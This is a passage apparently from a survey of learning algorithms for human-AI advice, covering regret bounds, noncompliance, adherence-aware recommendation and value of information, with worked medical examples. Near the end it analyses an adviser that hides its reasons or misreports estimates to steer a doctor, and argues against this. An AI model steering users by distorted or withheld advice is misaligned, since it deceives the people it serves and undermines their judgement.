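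The players can learn faster if their problems separate. Bordt and von Luxburg define policy space independence as the condition that, for any two programs $f_1, f_2$ and any two ways of reading $g_1, g_2$,

$$Y(g_1,f_1) - Y(g_1,f_2) = Y(g_2,f_1) - Y(g_2,f_2).$$

Replacing one program with another must change the average reward by the same amount whichever way the doctor reads the advice. Each player can then run EXP4 alone. The joint regret splits into the machine's regret and the person's, and if the machine has $M$ possible recommendations, the total is at most

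$$\sqrt{8T\max\{K,M\}\ln(\max\{N_1,N_2\})}.$$

Both numbers of policies are inside the logarithm. With $M = 2$, the running example gives about 858.

The condition holds if a fixed rule divides the cases between the two players, so that the doctor follows the machine's answer in some cases and ignores it in the rest. A better program then improves results in the machine's cases by the same amount, whatever the doctor does in hers. The condition can fail if the players learn the dividing rule at the same time as their own tasks.

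Policy space independence is hard to satisfy with real advice. Suppose one program is right in 80% of cases and another in 90%, and that doctors are as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice. Switching to the better program then gains eight percentage points with a doctor who follows the advice 80% of the time, but only four with a doctor who follows it 40% of the time. The condition fails even though both doctors would rank the programs in the same order. A doctor who is learning how far to trust the machine changes how often she follows its advice, so her learning alone breaks the condition.

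Fixing either player satisfies the condition automatically, since there is then only one $f$ or one $g$ to compare. Learning to defer belongs here. The usual theory treats the person as a fixed decision-maker, and the machine has $K + 1$ possible outputs, namely the $K$ actions and "leave it to the person". The bound is therefore

$$\sqrt{8T(K+1)\ln N_1},$$

or about 1,050 in the example. The constant 8 covers two learners, and Bordt and von Luxburg note that 2 is enough when only the machine learns, which halves the figure to about 526.

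The theorem doesn't show that machines learn more easily when they may decide some cases themselves. A selective adviser also has three possible outputs: it recommends treating, recommends waiting or shows nothing. If the doctor's reactions follow a fixed pattern, the theorem gives the same 526 for this adviser, even though she decides every case and may override any advice. Both problems are easy because the machine has few outputs and the doctor doesn't change. The machine can then treat "recommend treatment" as an action and learn its average result, overrides included. The lower bound of order $\sqrt{TN_1}$ also assumed an unchanging doctor, but there the machine had 100 different things it could tell her.

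A highlighted image can carry much more information about a patient than "treat" or "wait", but a richer set of possible messages takes longer to learn to use.

### Treatment recommendations and an open conjecture

In the remaining case, perhaps the most familiar, a program recommends yes or no on a loan, a university place or a treatment, and a person reviews the recommendation while still learning when to override it. There are two recommendations and two actions, and both players are now learning. If only one of them were learning, the bound would be about 429. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) derives bounds under full feedback for a person facing a fixed adviser. When both learn, the best known guarantee is again that of P2-EXP4, which equals $\sqrt{8TN_1\ln N_1}$, or 6,070, when $N_1 = N_2$.

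Bordt and von Luxburg conjecture that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, which would mean that every algorithm has regret of at least $c\sqrt{TN_1\ln N_1}$ on some problem. They think the worst case is a problem in which one program and one way of reading it form a matching pair that succeeds with probability $0.5 + \Delta$. Every other combination, including those with only one member of the pair, succeeds with probability $0.5$.

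Suppose $\Delta = 0.1$ and each side has 100 policies. If the doctor is still choosing her way of reading at random, the best program is paired with the matching way of reading in one case out of 100, so it succeeds in 50.1% of cases while the others succeed in 50%. Estimating a success rate to within a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 250,000 patients. Once the doctor has settled on the matching way of reading, the best program succeeds 60% of the time, and 100 patients give a fair indication that it is better. But she has the same trouble finding that way of reading while the machine is still searching for the best program, because each player's experimenting hides the difference in success rates that the other needs to detect.

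This makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it, because players who coordinate cleverly might search in a better order than a random one. The conjecture still appears to be open.

### How to read the worst-case figures

| Situation | Bound on expected regret | $T = 10{,}000$, $K = 2$, $N_1 = N_2 = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| No private information or opacity | $\sqrt{2TK\ln(N_1N_2)}$ | 607 |
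| P2-EXP4 | $\sqrt{2TKN_1\ln(N_1N_2)}$ | 6,070 |
| Policy space independence, two recommendations | $\sqrt{8T\max\{K,M\}\ln(\max\{N_1,N_2\})}$ | 858 |
| Learning to defer | $\sqrt{8T(K+1)\ln N_1}$ | 1,050 |

These figures are all upper bounds. A hospital that ran P2-EXP4 for 10,000 patients would lose at most 6,070 successful treatments on average, and it might lose far fewer. Only the lower bound, not a comparison of upper bounds, proves that one task is harder than the other. The theorem doesn't give the constant $c$, so the lower bound in this example is an unknown multiple of 1,000.

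The figure of 6,070 is useless at this scale. A doctor who chose between the two actions by coin toss would make the better choice at least half the time, so her regret could never exceed 5,000. The guarantee for P2-EXP4 is better than a coin toss only after about 14,700 patients. To guarantee an average loss of no more than five successes per 100 patients, P2-EXP4 needs about 1.47 million patients, a hundred times as many as players without private information or opacity would need. Few hospitals could wait for that many patients, so the method is practical only if the machine has few programs to choose from or the actual problem is much easier than the worst case.

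Regret is often lower than in the worst case, where the margins between policies are just small enough that the players can't detect them for most of the $T$ rounds. If one program is clearly better than the others, the players notice early. *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (Kao, Wei and Subramanian, 2021) proves for a similar game that regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$ when there is a fixed gap between the best choice and the rest.

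### Does the person have to give the order?

P2-EXP4 requires the doctor to tell the machine which program to run. Kao and colleagues study a game with no such message. A leader picks one of $A$ actions, a follower sees it and picks one of $B$ actions, and both observe the same reward. The leader never sees the follower's action, so a low reward might be due to either player's choice. To address this, the leader gives every action a larger bonus for being untested than a learner acting alone would, so it keeps trying each action long enough for the follower to find the best response. The regret is of order $\sqrt{ABT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

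With 100 choices on each side and 10,000 rounds, this again guarantees nothing, because the follower tests responses one by one and neither player has a context. If the doctor ran a method such as EXP4 separately for each program, the same argument would probably make the bound depend only logarithmically on $N_2$ again, but Kao and colleagues don't prove this. Their follower also has to see the leader's choice, while the doctor in the two-player model sees only a recommendation, which several programs might have produced. So the doctor may not need to choose the program as long as she knows which one is running, and a version number on the screen would be enough for that.

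Bordt and von Luxburg compare P2-EXP4 with the existing practice of training a handful of candidate systems on historical data and then testing which works best with doctors. The candidates are the machine's policies, and the doctors learn to read each one. Without further assumptions about the problem, they argue, this is close to the best that anyone can do in the worst case. The P2-EXP4 bound supports the advice to keep the list of candidates short, since it falls from 6,070 with 100 candidates to about 980 with four. However, the players then compete only with the best of those four. The comparison with existing practice is also loose, since a conventional trial usually assigns cases in fixed proportions until it ends, while P2-EXP4 moves them towards the better candidates as results come in.

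They regard the common practice of building one risk score and showing it to judges or doctors as the extreme case. It gives the machine a single policy, which they call "a very strong prior" about what will help the person. The machine then has nothing to learn, but nobody finds out whether another kind of output would have helped more.

The theory assumes that the players may experiment on every case, but in medicine they mostly may not, partly for ethical reasons. The authors reply that unrestricted online learning is the most favourable case. A hospital that retrains its system once a year is also learning from experience, but under an additional constraint, so the lower bound still applies. Learning from existing records would avoid live experiments. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* (2022) develops this approach for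 a cooperative game between a human and a machine. It assumes that what a player privately knows at one step doesn't depend on earlier steps, given the other observations at that step. This assumption fits a hospital ward badly, because a doctor who learns on Monday that her patient stopped taking the tablets still knows it on Tuesday.

### Players who are less than rational

No doctor could run P2-EXP4 in her head, since in the running example she would have to update 10,000 weights after every patient. Bordt and von Luxburg concede this but reply that their results describe two perfectly rational players with unlimited computing power. In general, players with ordinary limits can at best match them. They add that "the human" need not be one person, since doctors and judges also learn collectively how to interpret a system. This only partly answers the objection, because P2-EXP4 requires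 someone to record every result together with the program that was running, and people learning informally within a profession rarely do this.

The first reply is sound for the lower bound. The upper bounds are more open to challenge, because a rational player whose policies include ignoring the machine can always learn to ignore bad advice, and real people may not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who overlooks that she already has some of the machine's evidence. Suppose a blood test favours a disease by three to one, and the doctor's own examination counts against it by five to one. If the disease was as likely as not beforehand, the odds are now three to five, or a probability of about 38%. The machine, which has only the blood test, reports 75%. If she treats this as fresh evidence, she multiplies by three again and gets odds of nine to five, or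 64%, so she now thinks the disease is more likely than not, even though the machine gave her no new information. In this model, advice always helps when the two sets of evidence overlap little. At intermediate overlap, a weak machine does harm and withholding its advice is best, while a sufficiently capable one makes up for the double-counting.

The order in which a machine presents its options can do similar damage. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies a machine that shortlists some options and a person who picks one of them. The person can't choose outside the shortlist, so she has less freedom than in an advice-only setting. In one of the paper's models, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of options it puts in the wrong order. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses and each misordered pair halves a ranking's probability. The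 doctor and the machine are then each right 57% of the time alone. If the machine shows its top two and the doctor picks between them by her own independent ranking, they are right 60% of the time. If she instead takes the machine's order as the truth and departs from it only by random error, they are right 48% of the time. Donahue and colleagues prove that anchoring on the machine's order makes the joint result strictly worse in general.

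Some recent work replaces perfect rationality with conditions that people and programs might meet. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), a person and a model take turns stating their predictions, and each must be calibrated within the conversation. For example, among the cases where a doctor has just said 30% and the model answers 40%, the event should happen 40% of the time. If both are calibrated in this way, they agree to within $\epsilon$ in all but a fraction $\delta$ of cases after at most $1/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ turns, and their final predictions are more accurate than their initial ones. Agreement to within ten percentage points in nine cases out of ten could therefore take up to 1,000 turns per patient. The real number may be far smaller, as with the regret bounds, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful to a busy doctor.

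Bordt and von Luxburg asked whether some assumption weaker than policy space independence would still permit efficient learning. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give a positive answer for a related problem. Two parties see different features of each case and exchange only predictions, over several turns. Their predictions become about as accurate as the best rule in a chosen class that uses both sets of features, such as the best linear rule. The main requirement is a "weak learning" condition, which says that whenever some joint rule beats a constant guess, one of the parties must have a rule of its own that also beats the constant guess, at least slightly.

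The condition can fail. Suppose a drug works if and only if exactly one of two facts is true of the patient. Each fact is true half the time, independently of the other. The doctor knows whether the first is true, and the machine has data on the second. Both estimate a 50% chance of success, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although their combined information would predict the result with certainty.

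Collina and colleagues also prove that the exchange is necessary, because in some problems, even with linear rules, no way of combining a single prediction from each party matches the best rule on the pooled features. The single recommendation in the two-player model may therefore miss information that a short conversation would reveal. Their result doesn't settle the conjecture about treatment recommendations, though, because both parties in their setting learn the correct answer after every case, whereas Bordt and von Luxburg's players observe only the reward of the action taken.

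### Players who want different things

All of these results assume that the two players have the same goal. *I pick you choose* drops this assumption in a bandit problem where an algorithm suggests some of the options and a person makes the final choice. The person also wants to find the best option, but she may care more or less than the algorithm about immediate rewards.

This would be enough to undermine P2-EXP4. A doctor who thinks only of the patient in front of her always runs the program with the better record so far. Like the ward that gave up on a new drug after one failure, she may never find out that the other program is better. Even though the two goals differ only in their time horizon, the doctor has no reason to follow the algorithm that the guarantee depends on.

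The two players may not even share a goal. If an insurer's program counts a refused request as money saved while the reviewing clinician cares about the patient's health, they have no common reward $y_t$ to observe. Regret against the best pair of policies is then undefined until someone decides whose reward to add up, because the best pair depends on that choice.

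## What the adviser should maximise when its advice can be overridden

Even when a hospital's machine is built to pursue the same goal as its doctors, the hospital has to decide how to score the machine's advice. The recommendation value of a piece of advice is the expected outcome for patients when the machine gives it, whether or not the doctor follows it. The treatment value is the expected outcome if the doctor always carried out the recommended action. A machine built to maximise one can do badly on the other.

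### Two values for the same advice

Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, defines both values formally. Let $W$ be the machine's data on a patient, $Y(x)$ the patient's outcome under treatment $x$, and $C(z)$ the treatment that the patient actually gets if the machine recommends $z$. The function $C$ covers everything that happens between the screen and the patient, such as the doctor's judgement or the patient's refusal. For a rule $\pi$ that picks an option from the data, the recommendation value and the treatment value are

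$$V^{\mathrm{rec}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Y(C(\pi(W)))], \qquad V^{\mathrm{treat}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Y(\pi(W))].$$

Under direct control, every patient gets the recommended treatment, so $C(z) = z$ and the two formulas are identical. If some patients don't get the treatment the machine recommends, the formulas can differ. For example, suppose $z$ is the only treatment that works, and some patients don't get it when it is recommended. Then always choosing $z$ has a treatment value of 1 but a recommendation value below 1.

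The doctor's discretion can also make the recommendation value higher than the value of a treatment rule. In Della Penna's example, half of all patients need drug 1 and half need drug 2. The right drug always works and the wrong one always fails. The machine has the same data for every patient, but the doctor has a private signal that reveals which drug each one needs. The machine can either recommend drug 1, which she then gives, or leave the choice to her. If it always leaves the choice to her, every patient recovers, so this recommendation has a value of 1. A treatment rule that uses only the machine's data has to give everyone the same drug, so its value is 1/2.

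The signal doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right 70% of the time, the comparison is 0.7 against 0.5. But the example leaves out one competitor, a machine that could decide some cases itself and hand the others to the clinician. That machine would also reach 1, by handing over every case.

The best recommendation can also do worse than the best treatment rule. In one of Della Penna's simulated settings, the recommendation yields 0.69 and the treatment rule 0.90, because the existing way of passing on advice limits what a recommendation can achieve. Patients on the ward today would want the best recommendation, but redesigning how advice is passed on might help future patients more.

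In an advice-only setting, the recommendation value measures what the ward's patients actually get, so it is the natural target. But it depends on the ward's doctors and may change when they do, so someone writing a treatment guideline for other hospitals needs the treatment value.

### Which option gets the credit

The same choice comes up each time a learning system updates its estimates. Suppose it recommends a drug, the patient doesn't take it, and the patient recovers. The recovery could count for the drug, for going without it, or for neither. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, study this problem with the example of an app that suggests simple measures to people who have had a stroke. They compare three rules:

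- **Chosen** credits the result to the option that the machine recommended.
- **Actual** credits it to the option that the patient took.
- **Comply** counts the result only if the patient took the recommended option.

Chosen turns the problem into an ordinary bandit whose options are recommendations, so the usual regret guarantees apply to the value of recommendations. But it can be slow to learn. Suppose 70% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it. If 30% of patients take the drug whatever the machine recommends, another 30% never take it, and the remaining 40% follow the recommendation, then 64% recover when the machine recommends the drug and 56% when it doesn't. The difference is 8 percentage points instead of 20, so detecting it takes about six times as many patients.

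*Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (Stirn and Jebara, 2018) proves a related result for Thompson sampling, an algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. With two options, ignoring noncompliance never improves the known regret bound and usually worsens it. In the drug example, the bound's leading term grows about 2.6 times rather than six times, because each wrong recommendation now loses 8 points instead of 20. With more than two options, ignoring noncompliance can improve or worsen the bound.

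Actual avoids the dilution here because the drug helps everyone equally and the patients who take it are otherwise like those who don't. When the two groups differ, Actual can fail completely. Della Penna and colleagues describe rich patients, who always take a treatment, and poor patients, who take it only if the machine recommends it. The rich are healthier to begin with, and the treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing score by 0.25, from 1 to 0.75 for the rich and from 0 to −0.25 for the poor. If half the patients are rich and the machine recommends the treatment to a random half of all patients, the average scores are as follows.

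| Rule | Credited to treating | Credited to not treating | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.25 | 0.375 | Don't treat (right) |
| Actual | 0.42 | 0 | Treat (wrong) |
| Comply | 0.25 | 0 | Treat (wrong) |

Actual and Comply wrongly count the good health of the rich as an effect of the treatment, and more data doesn't correct this. A system that used either rule would end up recommending the treatment to everyone. Compared with never recommending it, this lowers the total score by 0.125 per patient, or 125 after 1,000 patients. The regret guarantee is lost because the shortfall keeps growing in proportion to the number of patients. With these scores, this happens whenever more than a quarter of the patients are rich. Doctors could cause the same error by operating on their fittest patients whatever the machine recommends.

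Della Penna and colleagues' remedy is to run all three rules at once. Three bandit algorithms each use one rule, and a fourth learns which of the three to follow. Because Chosen is one of the rules, the combination keeps a regret guarantee, though with a larger bound. A second method draws two suggestions from Thompson sampling under Chosen. It gives that advice if the two agree and otherwise uses the combined algorithm. In simulations based on data from the International Stroke Trial, the combined algorithm saved 9.2 more lives than random assignment and the second method saved 8.9 more. The best method that ignored compliance saved 7.9 more, so using the compliance data saved about one additional life.

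### The recommendation as an instrument

Actual fails because patients who take a treatment differ from patients who don't. A random recommendation avoids this problem because rich and poor patients receive it equally often. Economists call a variable like this an instrument because it affects people's outcomes only by changing which treatment they get.

With two options, the estimate is the difference in outcomes between patients with and without the recommendation, divided by the difference in the share who took the treatment. For the rich and poor patients, this is (0.25 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.25, the treatment's true effect. For the drug that 40% of patients took on recommendation, it is (0.64 − 0.56) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.20, which is also correct. If nobody does the opposite of what the machine recommends, the ratio gives the average effect on compliers, the people who do as it recommends.

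In *Instrument-Armed Bandits*, Kallus (2017) builds bandit algorithms on this idea and shows how much the best treatment can differ from the best recommendation. In his example, five eighths of people are compliers. The other three eighths get treatment 1 when the machine recommends 1 or 2, and treatment 2 when it recommends 3.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers' outcome under the treatment | 1 | −1 | 0 |
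| Other people's outcome under the treatment | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Treatment value | −0.875 | −0.625 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation value | −0.875 | −2.125 | 0 |

Treatment 2 is the best single treatment for the whole population, but recommending it is the worst advice, because compliers do badly on it and everyone else responds by taking treatment 1, which is terrible for them. The best advice is to recommend treatment 3, although it is not the best treatment for either group.

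A standard bandit algorithm that credits outcomes to its own recommendations will settle on recommending treatment 3. This maximises recommendation value, but treatment 3 is neither the best treatment for the population nor the best one for compliers, which is treatment 1. Each complier scores 0 when she could have scored 1, however long the algorithm runs. Kallus argues that regret should capture the causal effect of treatments, proves that standard algorithms can't in general keep such regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, and develops new algorithms that can. No algorithm in this example can give each group its best treatment, because no single recommendation gets treatment 1 to the compliers and treatment 2 to the others.

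Whether the standard algorithm has failed depends on the goal. For a hospital that can only advise, 0 is better than −0.625, the result of giving everyone treatment 2, but the failure matters to someone who wants to know which treatment works.

### When BRACE declines to answer

In Della Penna's 2026 paper, the user chooses the target before the algorithm, BRACE ("bandits with recommendations, abstention, and certified effects"), starts learning. BRACE gives recommendations at random and reviews the data each time the number of patients doubles. If the target is recommendation value, it compares the average outcomes after each recommendation and commits to a rule once that rule's lowest plausible value exceeds the highest plausible value of every other rule. Choosing a rule this way requires no theory of why people depart from the advice.

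For treatment value, BRACE has to work backwards from outcomes to treatments. In the drug example, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the recovery rates with and without the drug, the equations are

$$0.64 = 0.7\mu_1 + 0.3\mu_0, \qquad 0.56 = 0.3\mu_1 + 0.7\mu_0,$$

and the solution is $\mu_1 = 0.7$ and $\mu_0 = 0.5$. Now suppose the recommendation barely changes behaviour, so that 52% take the drug with it and 48% without. An error of one percentage point in the difference between the two outcome averages then shifts the estimated effect by 25 points.

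BRACE therefore checks whether it is safe to solve the equations. It multiplies its margin of error for the observed treatment rates by a factor that measures how much solving the equations magnifies errors, and solves them only if the product is at most 1/2. The factor is 2.5 in the original example and 25 in the second. With a 5% error probability, and if the observed rates match the true ones, BRACE passes the check after 1,024 patients in the original example and after 131,072 in the second. Until then, it gives only the range 0 to 1 for each treatment's success rate, which is correct but uninformative.

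An answer can pass the check and still be imprecise. After 1,024 patients, the margin around each success rate is about ±0.74, and narrowing it to about ±0.1 takes 65,536 patients.

A more serious problem is that the equations can give a wrong answer even when the check passes. They assume that, among patients who look alike to the machine, a treatment's advantage does not depend on how a patient's care responds to recommendations. Della Penna calls this homogeneity and points out that a clinician's private signal generally violates it. In the two-drug example, when the machine leaves the choice to a clinician who is right 70% of the time, half her patients get each drug and 70% recover. When it recommends drug 1, everyone gets drug 1 and 50% recover. Solving the equations gives drug 2 a success rate of 90%, but the true rate is 50%. The check passes because the recommendation clearly changes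 which drug people get, and more patients only make the wrong answer look more certain.

This is a problem in medicine, where doctors' private information is one of the main reasons for leaving decisions to them. The more a doctor's private information guides her overrides, the less reliable a treatment value estimated from them becomes. Overrides that come from habit or a general dislike of computers distort the estimate less. Della Penna advises weakening the claim or falling back on recommendation value if homogeneity is doubtful, which leaves a person, rather than the algorithm, to judge whether it is.

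When recommendations barely changed behaviour and the treatments were nearly equal, less cautious methods chose the wrong treatment in 10% to 70% of simulation runs, while BRACE gave no answer. BRACE's caution reduced reward in an easy setting, where it lost about 167 units while learning the best recommendation, compared with about one for a simple method that credits rewards to the treatment actually given. A better experiment can sometimes remove the need to abstain. Adding a third kind of recommendation, with an extended version of BRACE, narrowed an interval from the whole range to a width of about 0.18.

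### Advice that people will follow

If a hospital can estimate how often doctors follow each recommendation, it can calculate the value of each recommendation without trying them all. An invented example shows how much the rate at which doctors follow advice can matter. Treatment A works for 90% of patients, but doctors follow a recommendation of A only 30% of the time. Treatment B works for 80%, and doctors follow a recommendation of B 90% of the time. Otherwise, they use their default treatment, which works for 50%.

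- Advising A: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62
- Advising B: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

The gain from a piece of advice is the probability that the person follows it multiplied by its improvement over the default. The gain is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for A and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for B.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) gives the general theory. The invented case depends on doctors following the two recommendations at different rates. If they followed both equally often, A would be the better advice at any adherence above zero. The paper shows that when adherence is the same for every recommendation, its level never changes the best advice if the cases are independent, like separate patients who each need one decision. It treats adherence that varies by action as an extension.

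Their main result concerns sequences of decisions, where even a common adherence level can change the best advice. In their example, the usual course of action scores 0.5. A better plan starts with an unfamiliar step, which could be a new treatment, and scores 0.55 if the doctor follows it throughout. If she starts the plan and then returns to her old habits, the score is −0.45, because her habits are wrong for the new situation. A doctor who follows each piece of advice half the time never starts the plan in half the cases, completes it in a quarter and abandons it midway in a quarter:

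$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.55 + 0.25 \times (-0.45) = 0.275.$$

That is little more than half of what she would have scored with no advice. The better plan is worth recommending only if she follows more than 95% of the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring adherence can cause an arbitrarily large loss at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1.

Advice that takes adherence into account can never do worse than the usual practice, since the adviser can always recommend that practice. The value of such advice also never falls as adherence rises. If adherence is high enough, the adviser should recommend the best plan. In a simulated machine-repair problem, this was true at 88% adherence or more when the operator's habit was never to repair. At lower levels, ignoring adherence lost up to 13% of the achievable return. In a simplified medical problem with three drug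 doses, it lost up to 6.5%. These losses are much smaller than the worst case, and were calculated assuming that the designers know both the adherence level and what people do when they ignore the advice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in warehouses at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which researchers changed the recommended box size for orders where workers would probably have overruled the software. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Workers had good reasons for some overrides, because the software didn't account for items that fold or compress.

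### Learning adherence along the way

In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, the machine learns adherence while it advises. A person makes $H$ decisions in a row. At each step the machine observes the state $s$, such as a patient's condition, and either recommends an action or withholds advice. If it withholds advice, the person follows her own policy. If it recommends action $a$, she takes that action with probability $\theta(s,a)$, and otherwise picks among the other actions in her usual proportions.

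Under this definition, recommending an action can make it less likely. A doctor might order a scan in 60% of cases without advice, but in only 50% when the machine recommends one. If a scan is the better choice, the machine should give this doctor no advice.

Their algorithm UCB-AD assumes that everything except adherence is known. It works as follows:

1. Assume at first that the person follows all advice.
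2. Work out the best plan of advice under the current assumption.
3. Advise according to this plan for one full sequence of decisions, and record which advice the person follows.
4. Replace the assumed adherence for each state and action with the highest value that still fits the data, and return to step 2.

This kind of optimism is a standard way to explore. It works here because higher adherence can never lower the best achievable result, so an optimistic estimate of adherence gives an optimistic estimate of the outcome. If the person ignores the advice, the machine lowers its estimate of adherence and changes its plan. Untried advice keeps its high estimate, so the machine tries it if it looks promising enough.

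With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of sequences in which the advice falls short of the best by more than $\epsilon$ is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2S^2A}{\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. A general-purpose algorithm that doesn't exploit the structure of the problem needs $H$ times as many.

Their main experiment shows how loose such bounds are. It uses a version of the game *Flappy Bird* in which the player guides a bird past walls and collects stars on a grid with 7 rows and 20 columns. The game has 140 states, three actions and about 20 steps. With $\epsilon = 1$, a shortfall of one star per game, the bound for UCB-AD is about 23.5 million games, ignoring constant factors. Another of their algorithms, RFE-AD, starts with no knowledge of the game or the player. Its bound is of order $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$, or about 3.4 million games, seven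 times smaller. In the experiment, however, UCB-AD learned faster than both RFE-AD and a leading general-purpose algorithm, despite its larger bound.

A hospital rarely knows how its patients' conditions will develop or what its doctors would do unaided, so it is closer to the case where everything is unknown. For this case, Chen and colleagues also address the complaint that constant advice is annoying, by subtracting a penalty $\beta$ from the reward each time the machine advises. The machine then advises only if advising now, and as well as possible afterwards, earns at least $\beta$ more than giving no further advice. In the invented case with treatments A and B, advising B gains 0.27, so the machine would still advise it with a penalty of 0.2 but not with a penalty of 0.3. A user who finds $\beta$ hard to set can instead cap the average number of interventions.

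The algorithm for this version, RFE-$\beta$, first explores without regard to reward and then computes good advice for every possible penalty. Its sample complexity bound is of order $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$. While exploring, it gives the advice it is most uncertain about, which is harmless in a game but would be hard to justify with hospital patients.

With a penalty of 0.3, the machine learned to give advice where the player was weak. One simulated player chased stars and paid little attention to walls, and it got almost no advice in the first part of the map, which had many stars and no walls. Another avoided walls but missed stars, and got most of its advice in the parts with many stars. No human took part, and the simulated players followed advice at fixed rates, 90% for most recommendations and 70% for the most aggressive move. A real person's rate may change with experience. For example,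 a doctor who has just seen three pieces of bad advice will probably follow the fourth less readily. The experiments therefore test whether the algorithms work if the model is right, but not whether real people behave like the model.

The best recommendation depends on both how often people ignore advice and what they do instead. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, learn this from stored records of past responses, with random noise added to protect each record. They also show that an upper limit on how often people ignore advice can rule out some recommendations without using the records. Suppose three treatments work for 90%, 80% and 50% of patients, and doctors ignore at most one recommendation in ten. Recommending the best treatment then gives a success rate of at least 0.9 × 0.9 +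 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, while recommending the second-best gives at most 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. If doctors may ignore up to 70% of recommendations, these bounds no longer show which recommendation is better. Ma and colleagues have to assume that people's responses stayed the same while the records accumulated, and they tested their method only on synthetic drivers following another car.

### Is it honest to recommend the second-best treatment?

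In the example of treatments A and B, the machine estimates that A is better but recommends B. A doctor who sees that recommendation will assume that B is the best treatment for her patient. Nobody has told her that the machine chose it partly because it predicted she would reject A.

Recommending B may harm more than her dignity. If 30% adherence means that three doctors in ten always accept A and the other seven never do, the three who would have accepted A now give B, and their patients' chance of success falls from 90% to 80%. The policy also sustains doctors' reluctance, because they never see A succeed on the machine's advice. Adherence to A would have to rise only to 67.5% for A to become at least as good a recommendation as B.

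The manipulation is easier to see when the advice is a number. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) calculates what an adviser should report to bring a person's final estimate as close as possible to a target. Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 10%, the machine estimates it at 30%, and she gives both figures equal weight. If the machine reports 30%, she settles on 20%. To get her to 30%, it has to misreport its estimate as 50%.

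Such steering is also fragile. Liu and Sinchaisri mainly study an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI assistant such as ChatGPT. If the doctor consults an assistant half the time, it puts the risk at 10%, and she gives it the same weight as the machine's report and her own estimate, the machine's best report is about 56%. She then ends up at 33% without the assistant and 25% with it, but never at 30%. If she discovered the exaggeration, she would start to correct for it, and the machine would have to exaggerate further.

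In defence of B, doctors already do something similar. A doctor may prescribe a once-a-day pill instead of a slightly better one taken three times a day, because she knows the patient will forget, and nobody calls this dishonest. The unfamiliar plan in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example is much the same, since a plan that the ward will probably abandon halfway is worse for that patient. But in these cases the obstacle lies in carrying out the treatment, and the doctor could hear about it without any harm to the advice. With A and B, the obstacle may be the doctor's own opinion, which the machine works around instead of trying to change.

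Chen and colleagues could rightly reply that their machine accepts the person's own policy as it is and leaves her free to refuse. But being free to refuse B is of little use to her if she doesn't know that A is better. She also isn't completely free if she fears blame for departing from the advice when a patient dies.

Della Penna comes closest to arguing from the patients' side. He writes that patients in a trial may prefer a system that maximises recommendation value, because it matters to them whether the care they will actually receive works for people like them. Others may prefer a treatment rule they can understand and contest to a system that improves their outcomes through "opaque nudges". He thinks the choice should depend on which trade-offs between welfare, autonomy and transparency the participants and decision-makers would endorse. That is reasonable, but someone has to ask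 them, which is impossible if the adviser hides its reasons.

The conflict is also smaller than the example suggests, because the machine can report on both treatments. Suppose it reports that A works for 90% of patients and B for 80%. If the 30% of doctors who accept A choose it, another 60% choose B and the remaining 10% keep to the default, the success rate is 0.27 + 0.48 + 0.05 = 0.80. Recommending B alone gives 0.77, so reporting both does better without misleading anyone. It does worse only if mentioning A puts so many doctors off B that fewer than 50% of all doctors choose it. Calculation can't settle whether that would happen, but a hospital could test it.

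The FDA's preference for a list of options over a single answer supports the same conclusion. If software recommends B partly because it predicts that the doctor would refuse A, but leaves out that prediction, it arguably fails the FDA's fourth criterion, because she can't review the whole basis for the recommendation.

A hospital could therefore allow the machine only truthful messages and have it maximise recommendation value among those. The list of both treatments would qualify, as would silence, provided nobody takes it for reassurance. In the risk example, the machine would have to report 30%, and the doctor would settle on 20%. Liu and Sinchaisri suggest that an adviser that cannot distort its advice can still work on being believed, for instance by making its reasoning easier to follow. If the doctor came to give the machine's figure three times the weight of her own, the same honest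 report would bring her to 25%.

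## Showing advice always, or only when it helps

Honest advice can still make a doctor's decisions worse. On the invented ward, the program never misreports anything, but always showing its advice leads to 40 more wrong decisions than having no program. The hospital therefore needs to know, for each kind of patient, whether the doctor decides better with or without the advice.

### What seeing the advice is worth

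Giacchetta and colleagues measure this with the value of information. Let $x$ be the information about a case that is available before any advice appears. Let $r_0(x)$ be the expected error of a person who decides such a case without the machine's output, and $r_1(x)$ the expected error of a person who sees it. Then

$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x).$$

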